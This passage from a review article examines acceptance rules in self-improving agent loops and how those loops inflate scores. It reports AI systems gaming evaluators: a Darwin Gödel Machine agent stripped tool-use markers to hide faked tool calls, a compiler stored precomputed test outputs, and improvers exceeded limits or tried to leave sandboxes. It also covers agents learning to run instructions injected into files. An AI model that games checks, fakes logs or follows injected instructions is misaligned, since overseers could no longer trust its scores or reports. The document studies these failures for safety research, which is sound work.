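*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test based on betting. The loop starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the candidate at each task where the candidate and the incumbent get different results. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the loop checks the stake after every task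 and stops as soon as the result is clear, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. An ordinary significance test needs the number of tasks to be fixed in advance, and checking it repeatedly would raise the error rate.

In the example, the stake ends at 1.5⁵ × 0.5, or about 3.8, and PACE rejects the candidate. It takes eight straight wins to reach 20. The guarantee covers only one candidate at a time, so a loop that tests 100 useless rewrites may still accept up to five of them on average.

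Select-then-confirm splits the evaluation tasks in two, picks the best candidate on one half, and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar step in an agent that tests edits to itself at night. On the fourth night, the agent's own tests showed a small rise in completed tasks, but reserved tasks did not confirm the rise, and the agent withdrew the edit.

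A Bayes threshold also uses what earlier runs showed about typical rewrites. If the average rewrite changes true quality by μ points and the candidates' errors are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to accept when the measured gain exceeds

threshold = −μ *e*²/*s*².

In the earlier example, with μ = −3, *s* = 2 and *e* = 5, the threshold is 18.75 points. Rewrites would almost never reach it, so in practice the loop should keep the incumbent. With *e* = 1.25, the threshold falls to 1.2 points. Greedy acceptance has a threshold of zero, which is ideal only if the average rewrite neither helps nor harms.

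### Why stricter rules did not beat greedy acceptance

Hu and Tang compared these rules over whole runs. The table shows the average held-out gain, in points, when each loop had 16 selection items. For the Bayes rule, μ and *s* came from separate pilot runs.

| Model and task | Greedy | Significance test | Select-then-confirm | Bayes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
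| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Over all 32 pairs of runs, the Bayes threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that greedy acceptance is better, but it does make a large advantage for either of the other two rules unlikely. The significance test did clearly worse than greedy acceptance on TREC, where good rewrites were available. With the 7B model, it accepted one rewrite across eight runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 19, three of them harmful, and gained far more.

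PACE itself was not part of this comparison. Smaller exploratory experiments, with three runs per setting, tested a variant with a different betting scheme on TREC. With 16 items, the variant accepted no rewrites, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points with the 1.5B model. With 64 items, the variant gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance, but with the 7B model it gained 5.9, compared with 15.4.

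The stricter rules help with isolated decisions. When each decision used 16 fresh items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayes decision raised it by 0.28. But the rewrites the Bayes rule accepted were harmful about as often as those greedy acceptance let through (59% against 58%). It avoided losses mainly by accepting fewer rewrites, in 8% of decisions compared with 44%. Over a whole run, a loop that rarely accepts rewrites can also miss the large early gains, which leaves later rewrites with a worse starting point.

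### Lock-in on a reused evaluation set

When greedy acceptance reuses the same selection tasks, an incumbent's lucky score becomes the threshold that later rewrites must beat. Suppose an incumbent has a true success rate of 62% but scores 75% on those tasks by luck. A later rewrite with a true rate of 70% would typically score about 70% and be rejected. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in. The disadvantage is smaller if the rewrite resembles the incumbent closely enough to share some of its luck on those tasks.

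In the main study, the luck in the incumbent's score grew over the first rounds and then averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. When an accepted rewrite replaced an already selected incumbent, its measured gain was too high by an average of 5.2 points with 16 items, while the model for fresh items predicted 9.7. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because a candidate must be better or luckier to beat an incumbent whose score is already too high. That inflated score already made the incumbent harder to replace, which may also be why a stricter rule added so little.

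It is less clear whether lock-in makes a loop miss many real improvements. In runs with 256 items, the share of candidates that scored above the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that truly improved by more than 1.8 points also fell, from 32% to 2.3%, so there were few clear improvements left to miss in the later rounds.

Drawing new selection tasks every round would remove the incumbent's earlier luck from the comparison. In the one setting where the researchers tried this, the loops accepted 33 rewrites over three runs, compared with 16 for loops that reused their tasks, and a larger share of the accepted rewrites were harmful. The held-out gain was also smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. Three runs is a small sample, but the result makes sense if most rewrites are harmful, because each new draw gives a bad rewrite another chance to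 be lucky, while lock-in blocks some of those chances when tasks are reused.

Another possible remedy is to reduce the luck in the incumbent's score while keeping the same rule for comparing scores. In the SkillOpt-Lite experiment of Zeng and colleagues, averaging 16 validation passes did this and raised the final score.

### Experiments in which stricter rules did better

Shawn reached a more favourable conclusion about PACE in experiments with small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own prompts. In one experiment, he planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove for a large gain. On GSM8K, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve performance on a separate set of 120 problems. PACE made only the one useful change and needed about 18% fewer evaluations.

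With the 1.5B model, PACE and greedy acceptance both raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be luck. A plain significance test on a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE with both models. When the planted fault was milder, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE 14.

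In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers were random enough to make its scores fluctuate. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were useless or harmful. It lowered the weakest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy stayed at its starting level.

These results are more consistent with Hu and Tang's than they first appear. A strict rule does well when there is one obvious improvement, or none. TREC had many moderate improvements to find, and strictness hurt performance there. PACE is therefore a reasonable choice when it is important to avoid unnecessary changes, for example because someone has to review and maintain them, but the evidence that it produces better agents is weak.

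The strongest result in favour of a stricter rule comes from *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which adds a new acceptance rule to SkillOpt, a method that edits an agent's written skills. The rule requires a statistically reliable advantage, can count losses more heavily than wins, and rejects any edit that breaks more than a set share of the tasks the incumbent solved. SAGE's final score beat that of greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average.

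Winning 20 times out of 20 is unlikely to be chance. But the rule has three settings that the researchers tuned on separate data, while greedy acceptance has none, and the published scores have no error ranges. A version without the significance test gained 6.2 of the 8.7 points, so comparing the agents task by task and penalising losses seems to have mattered more than the test. The reported drop in broken tasks, from 42.8% to zero in one case, is hard to interpret because even an unchanged agent would fail some previously solved tasks on a rerun.

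SAGE's guarantee, like PACE's, applies to single comparisons. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly bounds the chance, at each step, of adopting a change whose true gain is too small. To cover a whole run, a rule must also deal with the fact that later rewrites depend on earlier results from the same tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, presented a method called REUSE that does this. The proposer learns only whether the loop accepted a rewrite, never the scores on the evaluation tasks. The method then divides a total error budget α over every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances, each of *K* candidates gets the budget

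δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)],

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* rounds in which the loop accepted something.

With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is 0.0016 in the first round. The acceptance test gets half of that, so a candidate needs 11 wins and no losses to pass. In round 100, after three acceptances, it would need 53 wins and no losses. A 60-task agent benchmark could almost never provide that much evidence, so REUSE is practical only when the loop can run thousands of evaluation tasks.

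Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop that improved programs for classifying forest types, with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 runs per rule. Greedy acceptance made 75 false promotions, about 19% of its promotions, while REUSE made none. Yet the final improvement was almost the same, 7.04 points for greedy acceptance and 7.02 for REUSE. A simpler correction that divided the error budget evenly over all comparisons also made no false promotions but gained only 2.35 points. Access to 20,000 separate examples helped REUSE, because its proposer could develop drafts on them before submitting them for acceptance. The experiment shows that a loop with plentiful data can avoid false promotions without losing performance, although a greedy loop can perform just as well despite making many.

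When a loop stops accepting rewrites, the acceptance record alone doesn't show why. In *Veritas* (2026), a 32-round loop for improving a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks accepted no harness edits after round 4. The proposals may have stopped helping, or the acceptance rules may have rejected small improvements.

### Provisional acceptance in DarwinX

A loop with an archive doesn't have to settle each rewrite's fate at once. DarwinX, the system that evolved the browser agent, admits rewrites on fairly weak evidence but requires more before they can influence the search. For each task, Zhang and colleagues calculate the change Δ in success rate from parent to child over several attempts. A child qualifies if

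Σ Δ > 0 and Σ max(−Δ, 0) ≤ δ,

where δ is now a tolerance for lost performance. The child must gain overall, and its losses on individual tasks must add up to no more than δ. For example, a child that gains 0.9 in total on some tasks and loses 0.6 on others has a positive net gain, but it fails if the tolerance is 0.5. Some tolerance is necessary because even an equally good child will do worse on a few tasks by chance.

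A model then reads the records and decides whether to promote the child. Before a promoted child can become a parent, the system tests it again, including on tasks that its ancestors could solve. The second test gives an estimate that doesn't include the luck that helped the child pass the first. Rejected versions stay in the archive, and the system can still use their lessons or combine their edits with those of other versions. In the browser experiment, the loop kept 26 rewrites and reverted 36.

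The rule appears to have preserved most existing abilities. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the evolved agent did better than the starting agent on 36 of 88 tasks, equally well on 43 and worse on 9. But the score inside the loop was unreliable even with repeated tests. It reached 100% on TerminalWorld, while the agent solved only three more held-out tasks than before. The loop chose its training subsets as it ran, so the perfect score may reflect easier tasks as well as luck and overfitting.

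Four specialised versions that had scored well in training each solved 24 to 27 of the 41 held-out tasks, and a version that merged their edits solved 28. Zhang and colleagues argue that this supports keeping a varied archive, but a one-task lead over the best specialist is weak evidence. None of the paper's five research questions compares the acceptance rule with a simpler one, so it is unknown how much the rule contributed to the system's large gains.

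### Estimating the gain on separate tasks

A small audit set can provide a fair estimate of the incumbent's quality, which its selection score does not provide under any of these acceptance rules. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the late incumbent on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 selection items used on its candidates.

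In 151 such runs, the selection score overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and reduced the error to 5.7 points. That is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so a 64-item audit can reveal a grossly inflated result but is too imprecise to confirm a modest gain. With 128 items, the error fell to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

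They also tried correcting the recorded gains without new evaluations, by shrinking each accepted rewrite's lead according to the estimated reliability ratio. This removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The correction reduced the gains too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, because it can't detect luck that all the candidates share.

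The audit stays unbiased only if nobody uses its results to choose the agent. If the person running the loop audits ten versions and deploys the one with the best result, the audit score becomes another selection score, and the winner's curse applies to it too.

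## How loops exploit flaws in the evaluator

A separate audit set removes luck from the estimate, but the same grader usually scores both the audit tasks and the tasks used for selection. If the grader has a flaw, an agent can exploit it as easily on the audit tasks as on the selection tasks, and both scores rise.

### Selection without intent

The loop keeps whatever scores higher, so gaming can arise without a plan to cheat. Zelikman and colleagues saw this in STOP, their system that rewrites its own improver. Each improver had limits on how often it could call the language model and the utility function. When the researchers did not strictly enforce these limits, most improvers at first stayed within them. Those that exceeded them performed better, presumably because they could try more solutions, so the loop favoured them. Rewrites also often dropped the written limits as a "simplification".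 An innocent simplification and a deliberate evasion can produce the same program with the same score, so the selector cannot distinguish them.

Noise in the scores makes a loop even more likely to select exploits over real improvements. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks. One rewrite raises its true success rate to 43%, while another exploits the grader on many tasks at once and passes 70%. By the simple formula used earlier, the real improvement outscores the original agent on 60 tasks only about 60% of the time, while the exploit almost always does.

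A stricter acceptance rule makes this worse. A significance test at the 5% level would accept the real improvement about 5% of the time and the exploit more than 90% of the time. Such rules protect a loop from rewrites that score well by chance, but an exploit raises the score every time.

### Faulty grading code

The simplest flaws are programming mistakes in the grader. In STOP's main test problem, the grader counted how many predicted labels matched the true ones and divided by the number of labels. One rewrite returned its predictions in an array with the wrong dimensions, and the grader reported an accuracy of over 1000% instead of raising an error.

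Numerical software can report an accuracy above 100% when it stretches two arrays to fit each other. If the predictions form a column and the labels form a row, the software compares every prediction with every label. With 30 labels, that makes 900 comparisons, of which about half match by chance. Dividing 450 matches by 30 gives an "accuracy" of 1500%. That number is obviously wrong, but a similar mistake that turned 60% into 85% could easily pass for progress.

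In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard operations, but outside users tested the programs and found that some of the speedups were false. In its correction, Sakana AI wrote that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company closed many of the loopholes and began revising its results.

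Zeng and colleagues found that a released version of the SpreadsheetBench grader treated every formula as an empty cell, even if the formula was correct. When a program writes a formula into a cell, the cell holds no result until spreadsheet software recalculates the workbook, and the grader skipped that step. Telling the agent to write computed values instead of formulas raised its success rate by 26 to 40 points, depending on the model. The gains were measured on 281 held-out tasks, so a standard held-out check would have confirmed them.

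All eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano discovered this behaviour. Zeng and colleagues then repaired the grader and ran the loops again. Writing values was still worth about 6 points, because the recalculation software could not evaluate some formulas. That is only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, about as much as the score varies by chance. Half of the 12 new sets of instructions stated the rule, but only 2 kept the behaviour. The loop reliably learned to write values when that was worth 30 points and mostly failed to when it was worth 6, which is good evidence that the size of the gain matters. The repair may also have made the behaviour harder to discover, since fewer failures pointed to it.

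Liu and colleagues reported a large gain on spreadsheet tasks from nearly the same rule, so a large part of that gain may be due to the same kind of flaw.

Even the repaired grader compares only the resulting values in the 151 of 281 test tasks whose instructions call for a formula. AHE, a method that rewrites the agent's code, gained 11 to 13 points on these tasks with two models and only 3 to 4 points on the others. A user who wants a formula that updates when the data change would find the higher-scoring agent less useful.

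### Graders that credit only one form of answer

Some graders work as written but reject correct answers in an unexpected form. The answer parser for AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, accepted only a bare integer. An unevolved agent with GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.5% with this parser. It scored 80.3% with a grader that also recognised the number inside mathematical notation, so the model could already solve most of the problems.

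Under the original grader, an evolved prompt raised the score to 51.0%, while a single sentence about the answer format raised it to 69.3%. Under the repaired grader, the evolved prompt's gain fell from 39.5 points to 2.5.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is for. If another program has to read the answers, the format is part of the job, and learning it makes the agent better at the job. But it would be wrong to report the result as a 40-point gain in mathematical ability.

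The version of OfficeQA released with SkillOpt-Lite left out an official instruction to answer with a bare value. With GPT-5.6 Luna, almost all of the evolved agent's 21-point gain came from learning to answer that way.

Tests for code can also require a solution to take one particular form. Of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that required specific implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the problem description never mentioned. In total, 82 of the audited problems had these or other flaws. OpenAI audited only problems that one of its models struggled with, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but those 82 alone make up 16% of it.

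When a test requires a detail that the problem description doesn't state, a correct repair can fail. An agent can still pass by guessing the detail, or because its model memorized the published fix during training. On these problems, a loop that selects by score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, rewards guessing or memorization rather than skill at repairing software.

### How much of the largest gains survives a repair

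Zeng and colleagues audited the largest reported gains on 12 benchmarks, using three models and two tests. For the one-rule test, a language model flagged evolved instructions that might explain the gain. The researchers checked each flagged instruction, wrote a single rule before running the test, and added it to the unevolved agent. The median recovery of 90% mentioned earlier covers the 27 combinations of model and benchmark that gained more than 3 points.

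The repair test rescored the same evolved agents after fixing the evaluation on the eight benchmarks where shortcuts had been found. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows the gains with GPT-5.6 Luna, in points.

| Benchmark | Original gain | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
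| LiveMathematicianBench (research mathematics) | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA (questions about document images) | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| PUPA (protecting users' private details) | 10.7 | 11.6 | no shortcut found |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 10.9 | 8.0 | no shortcut found |

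The one-rule test alone can't identify gaming. On PUPA, the rule told the agent to keep personal details out of requests to an outside service. The benchmark is meant to measure this, so the gain was real even though the rule fit in one sentence. The test shows only that a large gain can come from one change that helps on most tasks. Telling a useful change from a shortcut requires repairing the grader.

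The median of 0.8 points covers only benchmarks where the researchers had already found a shortcut, and they had chosen the 12 benchmarks for their large gains, so it doesn't show that nearly all gains from agent-rewriting loops are false. Still, eight out of 12 is a high proportion, and these were some of the results that made the methods look most impressive.

LiveMathematicianBench is an exception to the one-rule result. Its multiple-choice questions ask for the strongest statement that can be proved. Some include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result exists. This option appeared in 85 of the 177 released questions and was the right answer every time. An agent that chose it whenever it appeared would get 43% of the test questions right without doing any mathematics.

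Given a single sentence telling them to choose that option, the models did so in 4% to 54% of the test questions where it appeared, depending on the model, compared with 67% to 92% under the evolved instructions. The evolved instructions gave a reason for the choice, listed different wordings of the option and repeated the advice just before the final answer. The loop had found both a shortcut and instructions that made the models use it more often. The evolved instructions did not improve results on the 60 test questions without that option.

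Zeng and colleagues also checked whether the loops would find real improvements with a grader that was sound from the start. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, the text-rewriting methods gained at most 1.9 points, except for one 5.8-point gain that came from avoiding spreadsheet functions the recalculation software did not support. On HotpotQA, GEPA gained 3.5 to 8.9 points by finding more of the relevant articles. Loops can still make progress with a repaired grader, but the gains are smaller and harder to detect.

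### Tests that cover too little

A set of tests can leave out much of what matters even if every test is correct. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The loops in the paper's experiments revise a single program rather than an agent, but selection by test score works the same way.

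For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. For a database, separate tests checked that it could join tables, group rows and filter the groups. Hidden tests combined these features, as real queries do, without adding any requirements. The measure is

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under each of three search strategies. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none of the gaps reached zero. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it.

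Larger programs had more severe failures. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

In one search for a C compiler, an early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version, which contained a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs for the visible test programs, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the later version over the genuine compiler, as its scoring rule required.

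Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built features separately and they did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count such cases as reward hacking, but note that the agent was not deliberately cheating.

The gap is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates quality, but a poor measure of cheating. An honest agent of limited ability would also have a gap, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Whatever the cause of the gap, the selector can't distinguish a program that works from one that doesn't when both have nearly perfect visible scores.

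Human supervision doesn't necessarily prevent this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous supervision, and the compiler passed an established suite of over 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the additional failures, the compiler failed to reject an invalid program. The established suite checked only whether valid programs ran correctly, so nothing in the development process had rewarded error detection.

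An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, compared visible and real progress on two benchmarks over 100 optimisation steps. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the visible score was how fast a piece of GPU code ran by itself, and the hidden score was how fast a complete model trained when using that code. On ten ALE-Bench problems, the visible score used a limited set of test cases and the hidden score used the full set. The visible score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations.

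Some of these cases probably involved no exploit. If an operation takes 2% of a model's training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which small variations in timing can hide. On ALE-Bench, the best score on a few test cases also tends to overstate true performance because it is selected partly for luck (the winner's curse). The percentages therefore measure how often visible progress failed to carry over, whatever the reason.

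The problem grew as the search ran longer. After 10 steps, the share of KernelBench tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The extra 90 steps added many more visible gains than real ones, but someone watching only the visible score would have seen steady progress. The difference would have grown somewhat even if the proportion of false gains had stayed constant, because longer runs produce visible gains on more tasks.

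### Interfering with the measurement

An agent can also raise its score by changing something the evaluator relies on, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did in a side experiment on false reports of tool use. With very long inputs, its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case where the agent faked a log of passing unit tests. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as tested.

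The developers used the loop to try to fix this. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted this as imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It earned one point on a task if it avoided imitation, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

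In 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 through real repairs, including better records of tool calls and attempts to remove invented results from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites. It had stopped writing the markers and changed the log format, although its instructions said not to. The model could still invent tool use, but the evaluator could no longer detect it.

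A comment in the new code describes the change as replacing text markers with a structured format, which sounds like routine cleanup. Whatever the reason for the change, the score ranked the wrong agent first. Sakana AI credits the discovery to the system's traceable record of every code change.

The developers hid the detection code from the agent during rewriting, and they saw more gaming when they left it visible. Gaming still occurred with the code hidden because the evaluator depended on markers produced by code that the loop could rewrite. This single run on three tasks shows that a perfect score can take less work than a real repair, but it can't show how often such interference happens.

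Other kinds of interference include attempts to run code outside a safety sandbox. Zelikman and colleagues generated 10,000 improvers with each of two models, and under 1% of each set contained such attempts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes another kind of interference, benchmark exploits.

### Whether better-behaved models solve the problem

The loop should have fewer exploits to select if the model behind the proposer and the agent rarely cheats. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested exploited flawed task specifications. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased the rate.

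This can be consistent with SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps, because the SpecBench gap includes unfinished and poorly designed work. A more capable model can reduce such work even if it is no less likely to exploit a flaw.

Models released later in 2026 differ widely in how often they game tasks. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured this by testing agents in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

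A low rate per attempt is less reassuring in a loop that compares many candidates. Suppose each candidate independently exploits the grader with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *K* candidates does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each candidate has a 0.8% chance of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one does is 6% for 8 candidates and 47% for 80. At 4.1% per candidate, it is 28% for 8 and 96% for 80. If the exploit is worth 30 points and legitimate rewrites gain only a few, the exploit will usually win whenever it appears. Picking the best of 8 candidates then raises the exploit rate from 0.8% among candidates to about 6% among winners. Later versions start from the winner and inherit the exploit, so one occurrence can affect the rest of the run.

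These calculations are only illustrative, because Gray Swan measured how agents behave on tasks, not how often a proposer's rewrites game a score. Candidates in a loop are also not independent. If one grader has an obvious flaw, the same model may exploit it repeatedly, while another grader may give it no opportunity. MIRI cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game tasks in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one benchmark. An average over 25 scenarios is a poor guide to the rate for a particular evaluator, so anyone running a loop would need to measure the rate on their own evaluator.

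Better model behaviour also does little to prevent shortcuts that involve no dishonesty. A proposer that sees correct answers marked wrong for including a unit will tell the agent to leave out the unit, and one that sees formulas graded as empty cells will tell it to write values instead. Both rules are sensible responses to the feedback, and a perfectly honest model would probably write them too.

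## Harms and brittleness that the score does not measure

A sound grader removes such shortcuts, but it measures only what its tasks test. An agent can solve more tasks, including held-out ones, and still get worse at something nobody scored, such as refusing harmful requests or working in a cluttered folder.

### How an unscored property changes

Take the share of harmful requests that an agent refuses, and suppose it plays no part in the score. The loop keeps the best-scoring of several rewrites. If the refusal rate rises or falls in proportion to the score among those rewrites, its expected change with each accepted rewrite is

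change = *m* + *b* × *L*.

Here *m* is the average effect of a rewrite on the refusal rate, *L* is the winner's lead in measured score over the average rewrite, and *b* is the change in the refusal rate that goes with each extra point of score. Suppose rewrites lower the refusal rate by 1 point on average, and each extra point of score goes with a further 0.4-point drop. A winner with a 5-point lead then has a refusal rate 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 points lower than its parent's. Ten such rewrites in a row would lower the rate by 30 points, and the score could rise throughout.

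If *b* is positive, selection can improve the property without anyone measuring it. If *m* and *b* are both zero, the property still drifts, because no test corrects it. With random changes of about 2 points per rewrite, it would typically end up 10 points above or below its starting value after 25 rewrites.

The average effect *m* can be negative even without selection. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports that when models repeatedly rewrote expert-written skills without feedback, performance fell round after round. The rewrites moved each skill towards what the model would have written from the topic alone, and they dropped first the facts and steps that were new to the model. An experiment that restored lost items linked the decline to the missing content. A score can prevent this loss only if some of its tasks require the missing knowledge.

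### Refusals lost during self-improvement

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. The paper studied changes to the model's weights and to the agent's memory, tools and workflow (the fixed sequence of steps it follows). Safety fell after the weight changes tested, but the other three kinds of change are closer to the loops described here because they leave the model's weights unchanged.

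Shao and colleagues tested two agents on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests to write harmful code, before and after changes to one agent's memory and the other's workflow. The first, a coding agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The second used Qwen2.5-72B, and a search method called AFlow spent 20 rounds optimising how it solved short programming exercises.

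| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Harmful requests fulfilled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The memory result comes from comparing an agent with no memory to one with a block of coding strategies in its prompt. Any long block of coding advice might make a model more willing to write code, so the figures don't show how much of the drop in refusals comes from what the agent had learned. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still well below the original rate.

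The workflow result has a simpler explanation. The optimised workflow makes three separate attempts and then picks the best answer or combines them, which is a sensible way to solve programming exercises. On harmful requests, the last step tended to select the more detailed answer, such as working malicious code over a harmless simulation. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time and the workflow refused only when all three attempts did, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. The measured rate was 5.6%. Repeated attempts at one request probably aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking design can remove most refusals without changing how often the model refuses on a single attempt.

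The evidence on tools is weaker. In 25 test cases, an agent first did a harmless job that might lead it to build a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive that could overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second jobs. There is no baseline to compare this figure with, so it doesn't show that reusing a stored tool is less safe than writing a new one each time.

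Shao and colleagues also gave agents hand-written memories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. Leading models with those memories often repeated the action against the user's interests, which they never did without any memory. The test does not show how often agents in a self-improvement loop would write such memories themselves. One simulated customer-service agent that did build its own memory behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, which a single safety check early in the run would have missed.

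### Approval that teaches too broad a rule

Later studies found similar harms without any harmful material in the agent's experience. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that experience from benign tasks alone can make an agent less safe in high-risk situations, because a record of completed tasks encourages the agent to act rather than refuse. Adding experience of refusals reduced the damage but also made the agent refuse legitimate requests.

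*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way that praise can reinforce unsafe behavior. A user asks a personal agent to read a file and carry out the task described in it, then praises the result. The agent can learn to carry out tasks in files only when the user asks, or to carry out any task it finds in a file. Both rules earn the same praise, but the second exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the agent will read.

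The researchers tested this by planting similar tasks in new files and messages and asking the agent only for a report or summary. With GPT-OSS-120B, 12 rounds of praise and skill-writing raised the share of planted tasks the agent carried out from 4.7% to 53.5%. The share of requested tasks it completed also rose, from 90% to 100%, so a score based on requested work would have shown only improvement. Across four models, learned skills increased unauthorised actions by an average of 14.0 to 48.8 points. The planted tasks resembled the ones the agent had learned from, so the rates probably wouldn't hold for every kind of attack.

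In a further experiment with Qwen3.8-27B, the evolved agent carried out 35.8% of the planted tasks. Adding an equal number of conversations about files with no task in them left the rate at 35.0%. When the added files did contain a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%. Extra praise for correct behaviour helped only when it covered a case where the two rules lead to different actions.

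In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether harm survives in an agent's skill library. They ran 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, all with the same model, through 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Blocks of malicious tasks alternated with related benign ones, and each sequence ended with three benign tasks in a fresh session where only the skills remained. Compared with an agent that didn't evolve, success on benign tasks rose in 15 combinations, and completion of malicious tasks rose in 17 and fell in 4.

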